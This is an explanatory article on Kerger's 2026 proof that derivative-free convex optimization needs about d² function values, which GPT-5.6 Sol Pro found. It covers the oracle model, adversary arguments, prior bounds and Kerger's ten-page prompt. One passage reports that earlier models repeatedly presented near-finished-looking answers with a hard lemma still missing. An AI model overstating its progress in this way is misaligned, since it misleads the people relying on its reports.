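# Phillip Kerger's GPT-5.6 proof of a lower bound in zeroth-order convex optimization

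## The question: how many function values does it take to find a minimum?

Zeroth-order convex optimization means finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by measuring its height at one point after another, with no information about its slope. Phillip Kerger's *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (July 2026) shows that in d dimensions this takes on the order of d² measurements in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. A method from 1996 already needed only about that many, but the best earlier lower bound was of order d. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro found the first version of the proof in a 148-minute run, and Kerger credits the model, rather than himself, with solving the problem.

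Kerger is an assistant teaching professor of industrial engineering and operations research at UC Berkeley, with a doctorate in applied mathematics from Johns Hopkins University. The model he used belongs to the GPT‑5.6 family, which OpenAI released on July 9, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes Sol as the family's flagship and Sol Pro as the ChatGPT option for the highest-quality results on complex tasks. Kerger checked the first, weaker form of the lower bound in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A person or a model writes a proof in Lean as code, and a small, dedicated kernel checks every step.

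### The functions

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. In symbols, for any points x and y and any number λ between 0 and 1,

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y).

A function whose graph is shaped like a bowl or a V is convex. The maximum of several linear functions is also convex, since its graph is a bowl with flat sides. A function with two separate valleys is not convex. Convexity makes minimization manageable because a point that is lowest in its own neighbourhood is lowest everywhere, so a search cannot end up in the wrong valley.

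The functions in Kerger's theorem are defined on the unit ball, the set of points in d-dimensional space at distance at most 1 from the origin. The dimension d is the number of continuous variables, so a design with a hundred adjustable measurements is a problem with d = 100. Each function is 1-Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most the distance moved, |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖, and has the value 0 at the origin. These two conditions keep every value between −1 and 1, so a tolerance of 0.01 is equally strict for every function in the class. (An algorithm that returns the origin without evaluating the function is within 1 of the minimum.) One can rescale steeper functions and larger balls to this case. Kerger assumes nothing further, so the functions may have kinks.

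### What an oracle returns

Optimization theorists model access to an unknown function by an oracle, a source that answers queries about the function and is otherwise a closed box. A query is one request at one chosen point x. The function-value oracle, or zeroth-order oracle, returns the exact real number f(x) and nothing else. A first-order oracle returns f(x) together with a subgradient at x, a vector g such that

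f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨g, y − x⟩ for every y in the ball.

Here ⟨g, y − x⟩ is the inner product, so g is the slope of a plane that touches the graph at x and never rises above it. Where the function is smooth, the only subgradient is the ordinary gradient. At a kink there are many, and the oracle returns one of them.

For every y with ⟨g, y − x⟩ > 0, the inequality gives f(y) > f(x), so one answer that includes g rules out every point on one side of a plane through x as a minimizer. The value f(x) alone rules out no such region, because it doesn't show in which direction f decreases.

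People minimize functions without using slopes when they have to. Kerger points to designs that are evaluated by running a physical experiment or a computationally demanding simulator. *Full-low evaluation methods for derivative-free optimization* (2021) says these methods have applications in every field of engineering and applied science, wherever someone fits data to find good values for design or control variables. *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software* (2022), a thesis, advises against them whenever derivatives are practical to obtain. It gives the example of a simulator whose source code is available, since automatic differentiation tools may be able to compute the derivatives from the code.

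Real experiments and simulators also tend to be noisy, whereas Kerger's oracle returns exact function values. This makes the lower bound stronger, because an algorithm needs d² values even when they are exact.

### Counting queries

An algorithm here is a set of deterministic rules, meaning rules that involve no random choices. At each step, a rule computes the next query from the answers so far, and a final rule computes an output x̂ from all the answers. The output may be a point the algorithm never queried. The transcript of a run is the list of all its queries and answers.

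Only queries cost anything. Computation, memory and exact arithmetic with real numbers are free, whereas a repeated query or a rejected trial point counts like any other. The oracle complexity Q(d, ε) is then the smallest number T for which some algorithm, with at most T queries, guarantees

f(x̂) − min f ≤ ε for every function f in the class.

The accuracy ε is the most by which the function value at the returned point may exceed the true minimum. Nemirovski's 1994 Technion lecture notes, *Information-Based Complexity of Convex Programming*, define the same kind of quantity in two steps. The first step is to find, for each method, the function on which it needs the most queries. The second is to find the method that needs the fewest queries in its worst case. Because the method is fixed first, the bad function may depend on it.

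Nobody expects an exact formula for Q, and the theory works with growth rates. To write that Q is O(d²) means that for large d it is at most some constant times d², which is an upper bound. Ω(d²) means at least some constant times d², a lower bound, and Θ(d²) means both. A tilde over the letter means that the statement ignores powers of log d. Kerger's theorem, in which c, C and ε₀ are fixed positive constants, reads

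c · d² / log(d + 1) ≤ Q(d, ε₀/√d) ≤ C · d² · log²(d + 1),

or Q = Θ̃(d²) for short. Ignoring logarithms is a mild sort of rounding here. At d = 1,000,000 the natural logarithm of d is about 14, while the difference between d and d² is a factor of a million.

The square comes from using function values to estimate gradients. A method can query a point x, then query the point a small distance h away along each of the d coordinate axes. The difference between each new value and f(x), divided by h, approximates the slope in that coordinate. Approximating one gradient therefore takes d + 1 values, and a method that takes about d gradient steps needs about d(d + 1) values. With d = 100, the method would need about 100 queries to a first-order oracle or 10,100 to a value oracle. If each query took an hour of simulation, the first would take about four days and the second nearly fourteen months.

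For smooth functions, those whose slope changes gradually, this recipe can be made rigorous. The upper bound in *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization* (2026) is d + 1 evaluations for each step of an accelerated gradient method. The recipe can fail at a kink, such as the one f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) has at the origin. A small positive step along either axis gives a slope of 1, so the estimated gradient is (1, 1). But a plane through the origin with that gradient has height 1 at the point (½, ½), where the function's value is only ½. Since the plane rises above the graph, (1, 1) is not a subgradient. Vladimir Protasov's 1996 method uses roughly d² evaluations and also works for functions with kinks.

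It was unclear whether the extra factor of d was necessary, because a hundred values taken around one point should hold some information about the slope at a nearby point. Kerger's prompt to the model describes the standard pattern as "roughly d localization stages with roughly d new evaluations per stage", and suggests investigating whether later stages could reuse values from earlier ones. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a paper from the same month, also starts from the open question of whether value-only methods must use the additional factor of d that known methods do.

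A growth rate does not determine how many queries are needed at any particular d, and the constants in the proof are small. For d = 100, the explicit bound at the end of Kerger's argument rules out only algorithms that use five queries or fewer. The bound exceeds d only when d reaches about 3,400. The 10,100 in the example above is the number of queries one simple method uses, not a proven minimum for a hundred variables.

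### What a lower bound has to do

One can prove an upper bound by giving an algorithm and analysing it, but a lower bound must hold for every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Nemirovski remarks that at first glance it is unclear where such a bound could come from.

The class of algorithms is very wide. The rule for choosing queries may be discontinuous, so that a change in the fiftieth decimal of an answer sends the next query to the other side of the ball. Each answer is an exact real number with infinitely many digits, and an algorithm with unlimited memory may use all of them. Counting bits of information therefore gives no useful lower bound, and some families of functions that look difficult are easy. Suppose the unknown function is the distance to a hidden point c, which the algorithm must find. The point has d coordinates, and d + 1 exact distances from suitably placed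 points determine it, much as a satellite receiver works out its position, so no family of this kind can give a lower bound above order d.

The standard tool is a resisting oracle, an adversary that answers the queries without choosing a function in advance. It picks each answer during the run to reveal as little as possible, but at the end some single function in the class must agree with every answer. This is valid because the algorithm is deterministic. If it were run again with that function fixed from the start, it would receive the same answers, make the same queries and return the same output.

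Nemirovski works through a case with one variable. The functions are convex on the segment from −1 to 1, with values between 0 and 1, and the oracle is first-order, so it returns not only the function's value but also its slope. The adversary starts with f(x) = |x|, a V with its tip at 0. Suppose the first query is x = 0.3. Before answering, the adversary keeps a short piece of the function at the far left and flattens the rest into a shallow V, with its tip at −0.5 and slopes of 1/8 on either side. It then answers with the new function's value at 0.3, which is 0.9125, and its slope there, 1/8. Between −0.75 and −0.25 the function is now a V on a segment that the algorithm has not queried, so the adversary can repeat the step there. At each further query, it moves the tip into the half of the segment away from the query. Each time, the unqueried segment becomes four times shorter and the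 slopes in it eight times gentler. All earlier answers remain correct because the function changes only where there has been no earlier query.

After K queries, the untouched segment has length 2^(1−2K) and the slopes in it are 2^(−3K). Half the length times the slope is 2^(−5K), so every point outside the segment lies at least that far above the minimum. The algorithm's output is also outside the segment if it is counted as the last query. Any algorithm therefore needs at least about (1/5) · log₂(1/ε) queries to reach accuracy ε. Bisection, which queries the midpoint of the remaining segment and uses the sign of the slope to discard one half, needs at most log₂(1/ε) queries, rounded up. The two bounds differ by a factor of about five, so for one variable the number of queries needed grows in proportion to log(1/ε).

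With d variables, the adversary has more freedom. It only needs two functions to fit the same transcript at the end, with no point ε-accurate for both. The algorithm gives only one output, so it fails on at least one of them. The proof that GPT-5.6 Sol Pro found gives the adversary a strategy for answering on the order of d²/log d exact-value queries so that two such functions still fit the answers.

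## What was known before July 2026, and why the gap stayed open

For thirty years after 1996, nobody improved the exponent of either bound. The lower bound of order d came from the theory of first-order methods, and the upper bound of order d², up to logarithmic factors, came from Protasov's algorithm.

### The lower bound: one hidden sign per query

Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin founded the theory of oracle complexity, and their 1983 book is the usual reference for the first-order lower bound, which is of order min(d, 1/ε²). Nemirovski proves it in his lecture notes with another resisting oracle. On the unit ball the argument runs as follows. Fix a number M no larger than d and consider the functions

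f(x) = max over i ≤ M of (sᵢxᵢ + bᵢ),

where each sign sᵢ is +1 or −1 and each offset bᵢ is positive and tiny. At the start the adversary leaves all the signs open. When the first query arrives, it looks for the coordinate that is largest in absolute value among the first M, say the seventh, and gives s₇ the sign of x₇. It also sets b₇ and restricts the other offsets to at most half of b₇. The seventh piece now lies above all the others at the query point and in a small neighbourhood of it, whatever signs the others turn out to have. So the adversary can answer with the value and slope of that piece, and the algorithm learns one sign. At the next query the adversary does the same with the largest of the remaining coordinates, and halves the offsets again.

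Count the algorithm's output as its last point. After M − 1 queries and the output, the adversary has fixed every sign, and f is positive at every point the algorithm chose. But at the point with coordinates −sᵢ/√M, which lies in the ball, f is about −1/√M. No algorithm can therefore guarantee an accuracy better than about 1/√M with fewer than M queries. Choosing M as large as d and ε allow gives min(d, 1/ε²), up to rounding. (Subtracting the largest offset makes f zero at the origin, as Kerger's class requires.)

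Replacing the coordinate axes with random directions extends the lower bound to randomized algorithms. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds For Convex Optimization For All Orders of Smoothness* (Garg, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) reduces the proof to two facts about k hidden vectors: an algorithm must know all of them to reach an accuracy of order 1/√k, and with high probability each query reveals at most one.

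With subgradients, this many queries also suffice. Projected subgradient descent starts at the origin and moves a distance ε against the subgradient at each step. If a step leaves the ball, the method returns to the nearest point in the ball. As long as f at the current point exceeds its minimum by more than ε, each step reduces the squared distance to a minimizer by more than 2ε² − ε² = ε². The squared distance is at most 1 at the start, so the method reaches an ε-accurate point within about 1/ε² steps. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, both bounds are about 100 queries.

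Kerger's theorem concerns an accuracy ε of order d^(−1/2), where the two terms of min(d, 1/ε²) are of the same order. This is the largest ε at which a first-order method needs on the order of d queries. For much smaller ε, subgradient descent uses more queries than necessary, and Nemirovski gives a different method that needs at most about 2.18 · d · ln(1/ε) queries.

Any lower bound for a first-order oracle is also a lower bound for a value oracle. A value-only algorithm can run on a first-order oracle and ignore the subgradients, so if it needed fewer queries than the first-order bound, it would contradict that bound. This can be seen directly in Nemirovski's construction, where all the functions that remain possible agree on a whole neighbourhood of each query point, and therefore on the value there.

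That gives a lower bound of order d for value queries, but the same functions cannot give a bound of higher order, because a value can reveal a sign about as well as a subgradient can. If an algorithm queries the point at distance 1 along the i-th axis, the value is about 1 when sᵢ = +1 and about 0 when sᵢ = −1. After d such queries, the algorithm has determined every sign and can write down a minimizer. Zhang and Zhang point to a more general obstacle. Proofs of first-order lower bounds typically limit which directions the returned slopes can contain. The value at a point whose coordinates are all nonzero may depend on every hidden direction, and an algorithm can combine several values to estimate a slope, so limiting the slopes does not control what it learns.

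### The upper bound: shrinking a region without slopes

Protasov's method maintains a set and works on it in rounds. The first-order model for such methods is the centre-of-gravity method, which keeps a region known to contain a minimizer. It queries the region's centroid (its centre of mass), and the subgradient there rules out everything on one side of a plane through the centroid. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any plane through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37 percent, on each side, in any dimension. Halving the width of a d-dimensional region in every direction divides its volume by 2^d, and a reduction that large takes about 1.5d cuts in the worst case. The method therefore needs order d cuts even when each one removes a good share of the region.

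Without subgradients, an algorithm needs to compare values of f at several points before it can discard any part of the region. Suppose it has evaluated f at the three corners of a triangle, and corner v has the highest value. Let y be any point beyond v, so that v lies on the segment between y and some point s of the triangle. Convexity gives f(s) ≤ f(v), and f can't rise from s to v and then fall again, so f(y) ≥ f(v). These points y form a cone behind v, and the algorithm can discard the cone because no point in it improves on f(v). In d dimensions the same argument needs d + 1 corners, and the cone behind one corner can be a very small share of the region, so a method has to choose its evaluation points carefully.

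Protasov (1996), in *Algorithms for approximate calculation of the minimum of a convex function*, works with any continuous convex function, smooth or not, on a convex domain. He reduced the growth in function evaluations with the dimension d from d⁷ log²(d+1), the best he knew for a similar algorithm, to d² log(d+1). The algorithm maintains a set, and according to Lee, Sidford and Vempala (2017), in *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles*, each iteration computes the set's convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains it), John ellipsoid and centroid. The John ellipsoid is the largest ellipsoid inside a convex body. Enlarged d times about its centre, it covers the body, so it can be used to choose coordinates in which a long, thin region becomes roughly round. None of these computations requires a query, because Protasov assumes that the domain is known and counts only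 function evaluations.

The full query count is O(d² log d · log(1/ε)), where ε is the error relative to the range of the function's values. For functions in Kerger's class, that range is at most 2, so the absolute error is at most twice the relative error. When ε is of order d^(−1/2), log(1/ε) is about half of log d, and the count becomes O(d² log² d), which is the upper bound in Kerger's theorem.

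Protasov's method matters more for theory than for practice because its iterations require centroids. Finding the centroid of a general polytope is so hard that, as Nemirovski remarks, nobody can use the centre-of-gravity method in more than about four dimensions. Lee and colleagues found an algorithm with nearly the same query count that needs far less computation, about d³ arithmetic operations, again up to logarithms. It also works for functions with kinks, which defeat simple difference quotients, because a convex Lipschitz function is close to linear on almost every sufficiently small box, even if it has kinks elsewhere. The algorithm picks a random point near the point of interest, picks a second random point in a still smaller box around the first, and measures the difference across that box in each of the d coordinates. With good probability, the result is close enough to a subgradient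 to use in a cutting method. Each approximate subgradient takes about 2d function values, and a standard cutting method needs on the order of d such subgradients, up to logarithms.

Lee and colleagues also covered a harder setting, where the feasible region is hidden and a membership oracle returns only whether a queried point belongs to it. They suspected that their query counts for converting one kind of oracle into another had the best possible dependence on dimension, but they had no proof. The known lower bounds for minimizing a linear function over a hidden region were linear in d until Vempala (2026) proved one of order d²/log² d in *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies*.

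### Noisy values and pairs of values

Theorists had already shown in two related models that measuring values instead of slopes makes optimization harder by factors of d. In both models, each round draws a new random function whose average is f, and the algorithm receives only values of that function. With one-point feedback, it gets a single noisy value per draw. Two-point feedback lets it evaluate the same draw at two points, so much of the noise cancels in the difference.

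For two-point feedback, the expected error after T rounds is of order √(d/T). Kerger cites John Duchi and colleagues (2015) and Ohad Shamir (2017) for this rate and the matching lower bounds. Reaching error ε therefore takes on the order of d/ε² rounds, which is d² when ε = d^(−1/2). For one-point feedback, Shamir showed in 2013 that the error can be of order d/√T even for smooth functions with strong curvature, so reaching error ε can take on the order of d²/ε² rounds, or d³ at the same accuracy.

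The two-point algorithm also works without noise, since a fixed function is a special case of a random one. Zhang and Zhang use this to get an upper bound of order d/ε² exact values for randomized algorithms. This bound is better than Protasov's count for coarse accuracies and is again d² at ε = d^(−1/2). The known algorithms therefore needed on the order of d · min(d, 1/ε²) values up to logarithms, while the known lower bound was min(d, 1/ε²), which left an unexplained factor of d at every accuracy.

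The lower bounds for noisy models do not carry over in the same way, because their proofs depend largely on the noise. Suppose two candidate functions differ by 0.001 at the query point. One exact measurement is enough to tell them apart, but if each measurement has a random error of size about 1, it takes on the order of a million. The proofs get their bounds from the number of noisy answers needed to separate the candidates, and that argument does not apply to exact answers.

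### The shortcut through memory

A more tempting route to a better bound is to limit the algorithm's memory. In *Open Problem*, Woodworth and Srebro (2019) asked how many first-order queries an algorithm needs if it can do unlimited computation with real numbers while processing each answer but can carry only M bits to the next query. The centre-of-gravity method needs on the order of d log(1/ε) queries but about d² log²(1/ε) bits, because it has to remember all the cuts. Gradient descent needs only about d log(1/ε) bits, little more than it takes to write down a point, but it needs 1/ε² queries. Woodworth and Srebro offered $200 or a meal at a one-star Michelin restaurant to anyone who could settle whether achieving the smallest query count requires quadratic memory.

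Two groups then proved trade-offs between memory and queries, both listed in Kerger's prompt to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. In 2022, Annie Marsden, Vatsal Sharan, Aaron Sidford and Gregory Valiant showed that an algorithm with at most d^(5/4−δ) bits of memory needs at least on the order of d^(1+4δ/3) queries, up to logarithmic factors, when the accuracy ε is a suitable inverse power of d. In 2023, Moïse Blanchard, Junhui Zhang and Patrick Jaillet showed that a deterministic algorithm with at most d^(2−δ) bits needs at least on the order of d^(1+δ/3) queries at accuracy d^(−4), for δ between 0 and 1.

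A value-only algorithm receives one number per query, so it seems to need little memory. If it makes T = d^a queries and its whole transcript fits into about d^a bits, it is a first-order algorithm that uses about d^a bits of memory and ignores the subgradients. The trade-offs then apply to it.

- In the theorem of Marsden and colleagues, a = 5/4 − δ, so δ = 5/4 − a. The number of queries must satisfy a ≥ 1 + (4/3)(5/4 − a) = 8/3 − 4a/3, which gives a ≥ 8/7.
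- In the theorem of Blanchard and colleagues, a = 2 − δ, so δ = 2 − a. Now a ≥ 1 + (2 − a)/3 = 5/3 − a/3, which gives a ≥ 5/4.

At d = 10,000, these exponents would raise the lower bound from 10,000 to about 37,000 and 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, still far below d², which is 100 million. Even if the argument worked, most of the gap would remain. At accuracy d^(−1/2), it would not improve the bound, because gradient descent is already optimal there in both queries and memory, up to logarithms.

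The argument doesn't work, because an exact real number need not fit into a few bits. Suppose f(x) = ⟨g, x⟩ is a linear function, where each coordinate of g is a digit from 0 to 9 times a known scaling factor that keeps f 1-Lipschitz. The algorithm queries a point proportional to (1, 1/10, 1/100, …) and divides the known factors out of the answer. The digits of the result are then the digits in g's coordinates, in order. The algorithm thus learns d hidden numbers from a single value, and a transcript of T such answers can take on the order of T · d bits.

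Rounding the answers does not make the shortcut work, because an algorithm with discontinuous rules may behave completely differently when given rounded answers. To use the memory theorems, one would first have to show that every value-only algorithm can be converted into one with a short transcript, or find hard functions whose exact values carry little usable information.

Counting bits was unlikely to reach d² for another reason. Woodworth and Srebro estimate that writing down an ε-accurate point takes only on the order of d log(1/ε) bits, which is d log d at these accuracies. A proof that counts each query as revealing at least one bit of that point cannot give a larger lower bound. To reach d², a proof has to show that each query, though it returns an exact real number, typically reveals only about 1/d of a bit about the minimizer's location, up to logarithmic factors.

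### Bits and inner products

The closest earlier result was a lower bound of order d² for two oracles that reveal slope information one bit at a time. Basu, Kerger and Molinaro (2025), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Binary First-Order Oracles for Convex Optimization*, studied the feasibility problem, in which an algorithm must find a point of a hidden convex set inside a known box, or report that the set is empty. When a query point lies outside the set, a plane separates the two, and the algorithm learns about that plane's normal vector only through the oracle. A bit oracle returns one bit of one coordinate of the vector, both chosen by the algorithm. An inner-product oracle returns whether the vector has a positive inner product with a direction the algorithm chooses.

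For binary answers, the memory shortcut is sound, since T one-bit answers fit into T bits. Combined with the theorem of Marsden and colleagues, it gave the best earlier lower bound, with an exponent of 8/7. The best algorithms needed about d² queries because they used the answers to determine each normal vector to sufficient precision, then passed it to a cutting method.

Basu and colleagues closed this gap with a direct adversary argument. For the inner-product oracle, the adversary answers the first d/2 queries with 0. The query points and directions impose fewer than d conditions, so some plane still passes through all the points and has a normal perpendicular to all the directions. This plane makes every answer of 0 correct, and the hidden set can lie anywhere in a slab just to one side of it. The adversary then reveals the plane in response to queries outside the slab, and repeats the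 strategy inside it with one dimension fewer. The rounds take d/2, (d−1)/2, … queries, at least d²/8 in total, and at the end two disjoint sets can still fit all the answers.

The argument holds even if the oracle returns every digit of the inner product, so unlimited precision does not rule out every bound of this kind. The argument is hard to carry over to function values for two other reasons. First, the difficulty in the feasibility problem comes entirely from the hidden set, since the objective is zero everywhere and a value oracle would always return 0, whereas in Kerger's problem the set is a known ball and the difficulty comes entirely from the function. Second, an adversary that answers with an inner product of 0 can still choose the plane later, as long as some perpendicular direction remains, but a function value fixes the height of the graph at a point, and the adversary must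 fit every later choice to that height while keeping the function convex.

Basu and colleagues conjectured that a lower bound of order d² also holds for minimizing a Lipschitz function with their two oracles. They added that, as far as they knew, nobody knew whether such a bound holds even when the oracle reveals only function values. Kerger put the question about function values to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in July 2026.

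## How the proof was obtained: the prompt, the two runs and the cost

### A year of attempts

Kerger had worked on the problem on and off for about a year before GPT-5.6 solved it. Other researchers had tried it too, and at the optimization conference ICCOPT in 2025 he heard someone say "we have no idea" how to solve it. Replying to a sceptical commenter on Hacker News, he wrote that he had tried the problem on each new language model when it came out and that GPT-5.6 was the first to solve it. He added that he has no affiliation with OpenAI and pays for his own subscription.

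GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 kept failing in the same way. Their answers described great progress, with only one lemma (an auxiliary statement) left to prove, and explained why the full result would follow from it. Kerger would then work on the lemma with GPT-5.5 and make no progress. Such an answer can look almost finished but contain very little, because the missing lemma may be as hard as the original problem. The claim that each exact value reveals only about 1/d of a bit about the minimizer would be such a lemma.

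Kerger has shared one of these conversations, with GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro* describes this model as a version of GPT-5.5 that uses more compute to think harder, and says that some requests take several minutes. Kerger told the model to use maxima of affine functions (linear functions plus constants) as the hard functions. The eventual proof does use functions from this family, maxima of d/2 linear functions. The model worked for four minutes before its first reply, and most of Kerger's later messages just told it to keep going. He was running several sessions in parallel to push the model deeper into different approaches, and says he was a bit frustrated by then.

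Choosing the right family of functions still left most of the work to do. The adversary needed a rule for answering any query, and someone had to prove that the answers leave enough undetermined. Kerger says only so many families are worth trying. About d exact values may be enough to determine d unknown numbers, so the natural candidates have on the order of d² unknowns. Kerger thinks quadratic functions, which have about d²/2 coefficients, would also have been a reasonable choice.

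### GPT-5.6 and its Pro mode

In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and announced that the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory that had been open for about 50 years. The conjecture states that if a network of points and edges has no edge whose removal would cut part of the network off, then it has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. OpenAI also published the prompt. After seeing the result, Kerger decided to write a much more elaborate prompt for his own problem, following the same pattern.

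Kerger used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, while OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which splits a task among several agents, or instances of the model working in parallel. Ultra uses four agents by default. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, OpenAI's run used 64 subagents and took just under an hour. At the release, OpenAI said that Pro and Enterprise subscribers could select Sol Pro in chats, while Ultra was available only in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, the company's coding tool.

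OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.6*, explains that pro mode applies more model work to a request before returning a single answer. This can make answers to difficult questions more reliable, but it takes longer and uses more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Developers switch pro mode on for the ordinary Sol model. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the mode is independent of the "effort" setting, which controls how much the model reasons with pro mode on or off. Neither guide explains how pro mode divides the extra work, such as whether it runs several attempts at once. Both guides describe the programming interface, and the Pro option in ChatGPT may differ.

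Kerger's prompt nevertheless instructs the model to use up to 64 agents at once. OpenAI's documents list coordinated agents as a feature of ultra and of a separate test version for developers, but do not mention them under pro mode. Kerger's appendix gives the length of the run but not what the model did with this instruction. The model may have taken the agents' roles one after another in its own reasoning, or Pro may do something similar internally. OpenAI does not disclose its models' raw reasoning, and the final answer does not show which happened. Much of the advice about agents is also useful to a single reasoner, such as pursuing several approaches, dropping one that ends in a lemma as hard as the original problem, and looking for flaws in any finished proof.

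### What the prompt contains

The prompt fills ten pages of the preprint's appendix. It begins by specifying the ball, the class of functions, the exact-value oracle and the rules for counting queries. The task is to determine how Q(d, d^(−4)) grows with d, up to powers of log d. A solution must state the growth rate and prove upper and lower bounds for it.

The accuracy d^(−4) is very fine, one part in a hundred million for d = 100. A finer accuracy makes a lower bound easier to prove because the algorithm has to do more. It hardly affects Protasov's upper bound, which grows only with log(1/ε). Kerger has said he deliberately set a relatively small error. The same accuracy appears in the memory theorem of Blanchard, Zhang and Jaillet, which the prompt cites.

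The next instruction is to assume that the problem can be fully resolved, and not to stop merely because it is open. The prompt allows for a lower bound of order d², a faster algorithm with a matching lower bound, or a growth rate in between. Kerger was hoping for the lower bound, and says a reader can probably tell. An algorithm that needed only on the order of d function values would make optimization without gradients about as fast as with them, which he would have found shocking because so much practical optimization relies on gradients.

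The prompt then gives a literature checkpoint that covers Protasov's upper bound, Woodworth and Srebro's open problem, and the two trade-offs between memory and queries. The checkpoint also includes a warning that the shortcut through memory is known to fail with exact real numbers. It leaves out the closest earlier result, the lower bound that Kerger had proved with Basu and Molinaro for oracles that reveal bits or inner products.

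The prompt then lists 23 kinds of result that do not count. They include a lower bound of order d^(5/4) or d^(3/2) without a matching algorithm, although either would have been the best lower bound known. They also include results for noisy or rounded values, proofs that treat a real number as a single bit, and adversaries whose answers no single convex function can produce. The prompt also rules out any proof that depends on an unproved "stability lemma" or on a statement as strong as the original problem, which is the kind of answer Kerger kept getting from GPT-5.5.

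The prompt suggests ten families of approaches, each with leads to follow and mistakes to avoid. Three of them look for faster algorithms, for example by reusing old function values or finding a cutting plane from fewer than d new ones. Others concern resisting oracles, information and memory, topology, and hard functions built from many flat pieces. Another covers computer experiments in low dimensions, which may disprove a proposed lemma but can't count as proof.

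The main ingredients of the proof appear in three of the families. The prompt lists maxima of affine functions and support functions under hard instances, an adversary that keeps many minimizers possible under resisting oracles, and volumes and widths under convex geometry. But it contains no formula for the hard functions and no rule for the adversary's answers, and it also lists dozens of ingredients that the proof does not use.

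Any candidate proof must then pass an audit, with 14 checks for a lower bound and 12 for an upper bound. One check is whether the last digits of an answer could encode the hidden function. Another is whether the quantifiers are in the right order, so that for every algorithm with too few queries there is one fixed function on which it fails. A third is whether the main lemma merely restates the theorem. If an audit finds an error, the repaired proof must repeat the whole audit.

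The closing instructions forbid the model to return a partial result, a missing lemma or a "best effort" report. A model told to assume that a proof exists and never to answer without one may produce a false proof that looks complete. The audits are meant to counter this, but the same model carries them out, so Kerger still had to check the result by other means.

### Who wrote the prompt

Kerger had GPT-5.6 Sol help write the prompt. He asked it to combine closely related work and its methods, his own earlier ideas, and OpenAI's prompt, which he expected to contain the important mechanisms for directing the agents. He says Sol contributed a lot of the text in the part that begins with the list of results that do not count. That part makes up well over half of the prompt and includes the approach families and the audits, so one cannot attribute each line to a single author.

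The prompt borrows from OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*, which has the same instructions in much the same words. Both prompts call for up to 64 agents without a fixed division of labour. Both tell the model not to reveal the favoured approach to most agents in the early rounds, so that they don't all converge on the same attractive but incomplete idea. Both also require a register of approaches grouped by their mathematical content, and reject progress reports that contain no mathematics. They differ mostly in the detail that Kerger and Sol added.

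| | OpenAI's prompt | Kerger's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About two pages | Ten pages |
| Assumption | A proof of the conjecture exists | A complete answer is obtainable, whichever way it goes |
| Insufficient results | A short list in one paragraph | 23 separate entries |
| Approaches | One sentence of general suggestions | Ten families with specific leads and warnings |
| Errors to check for | Seven | 14 for a lower bound, 12 for an upper bound |
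| Web search | Only for background and standard theorems | Also for recent results, which the model must then prove and audit |
| Minimum time | Eight hours | None |
| If no proof survives | One line allows a report of the strongest result and its remaining gap | No such allowance |

The last row matters most because, for months, Kerger had been getting reports with an exact remaining gap instead of a complete proof. OpenAI's prompt is inconsistent about whether such a report is acceptable. One line allows the model to report its best derivation and the exact remaining gap, but a later line requires it to return only with a complete proof. Kerger's prompt includes only the stricter instruction.

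The model finished the cycle double cover proof in under an hour despite the eight-hour minimum, so it evidently did not treat the figure as binding. One expert quoted in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* described most of OpenAI's prompt as scaffolding to make the model put in the necessary effort. On that reading, the eight hours and the 64 agents matter more as signals of how hard the model should try than as exact requirements.

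### The two runs

In the first run, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro worked for 148 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for GPT-5.5 Pro's first reply. It returned a proof that on the order of d² function values are necessary, up to logarithmic factors, at the requested accuracy of d^(−4). Kerger notes that the argument also works at the coarser accuracy d^(−3). He checked the proof himself and then in Lean.

For the second run, Kerger opened a new chat and gave the model a similar prompt and the first proof. After 230 minutes it returned the main improvement, a lower bound of the same order at accuracy d^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, this raises the permitted error for d = 100 from one millionth to one tenth. An algorithm that is accurate to within a millionth is also accurate to within a tenth, so the new bound implies the first, apart from constants. The new accuracy also allows the cleanest comparison with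 first-order methods.

Kerger's preprint followed on July 14, five days after the release of GPT-5.6. It presents the refined proof, and its appendix links to both chats and reproduces the first prompt in full. Kerger takes full responsibility for every statement and proof in the paper.

### How much the prompt mattered

Kerger found GPT-5.6 Sol much better at this problem than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and thinks the long prompt probably helped a lot. He says his earlier prompts did not spell out what would count as a solution or tell the model to return only with a definitive answer. The successful attempt therefore differed from the failed ones in both the model and the prompt. Separating the two effects would require running the long prompt several times on GPT-5.5 Pro and a short one several times on GPT-5.6 Sol Pro.

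Some evidence suggests that the newer model is better at mathematics in general. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% and GPT-5.5 scored 72.5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. This is a clear improvement, but GPT-5.5 was already solving most of the problems. The benchmark consists of fully specified questions with known answers, so it does not measure whether a model will keep working on an open problem or stop after four minutes.

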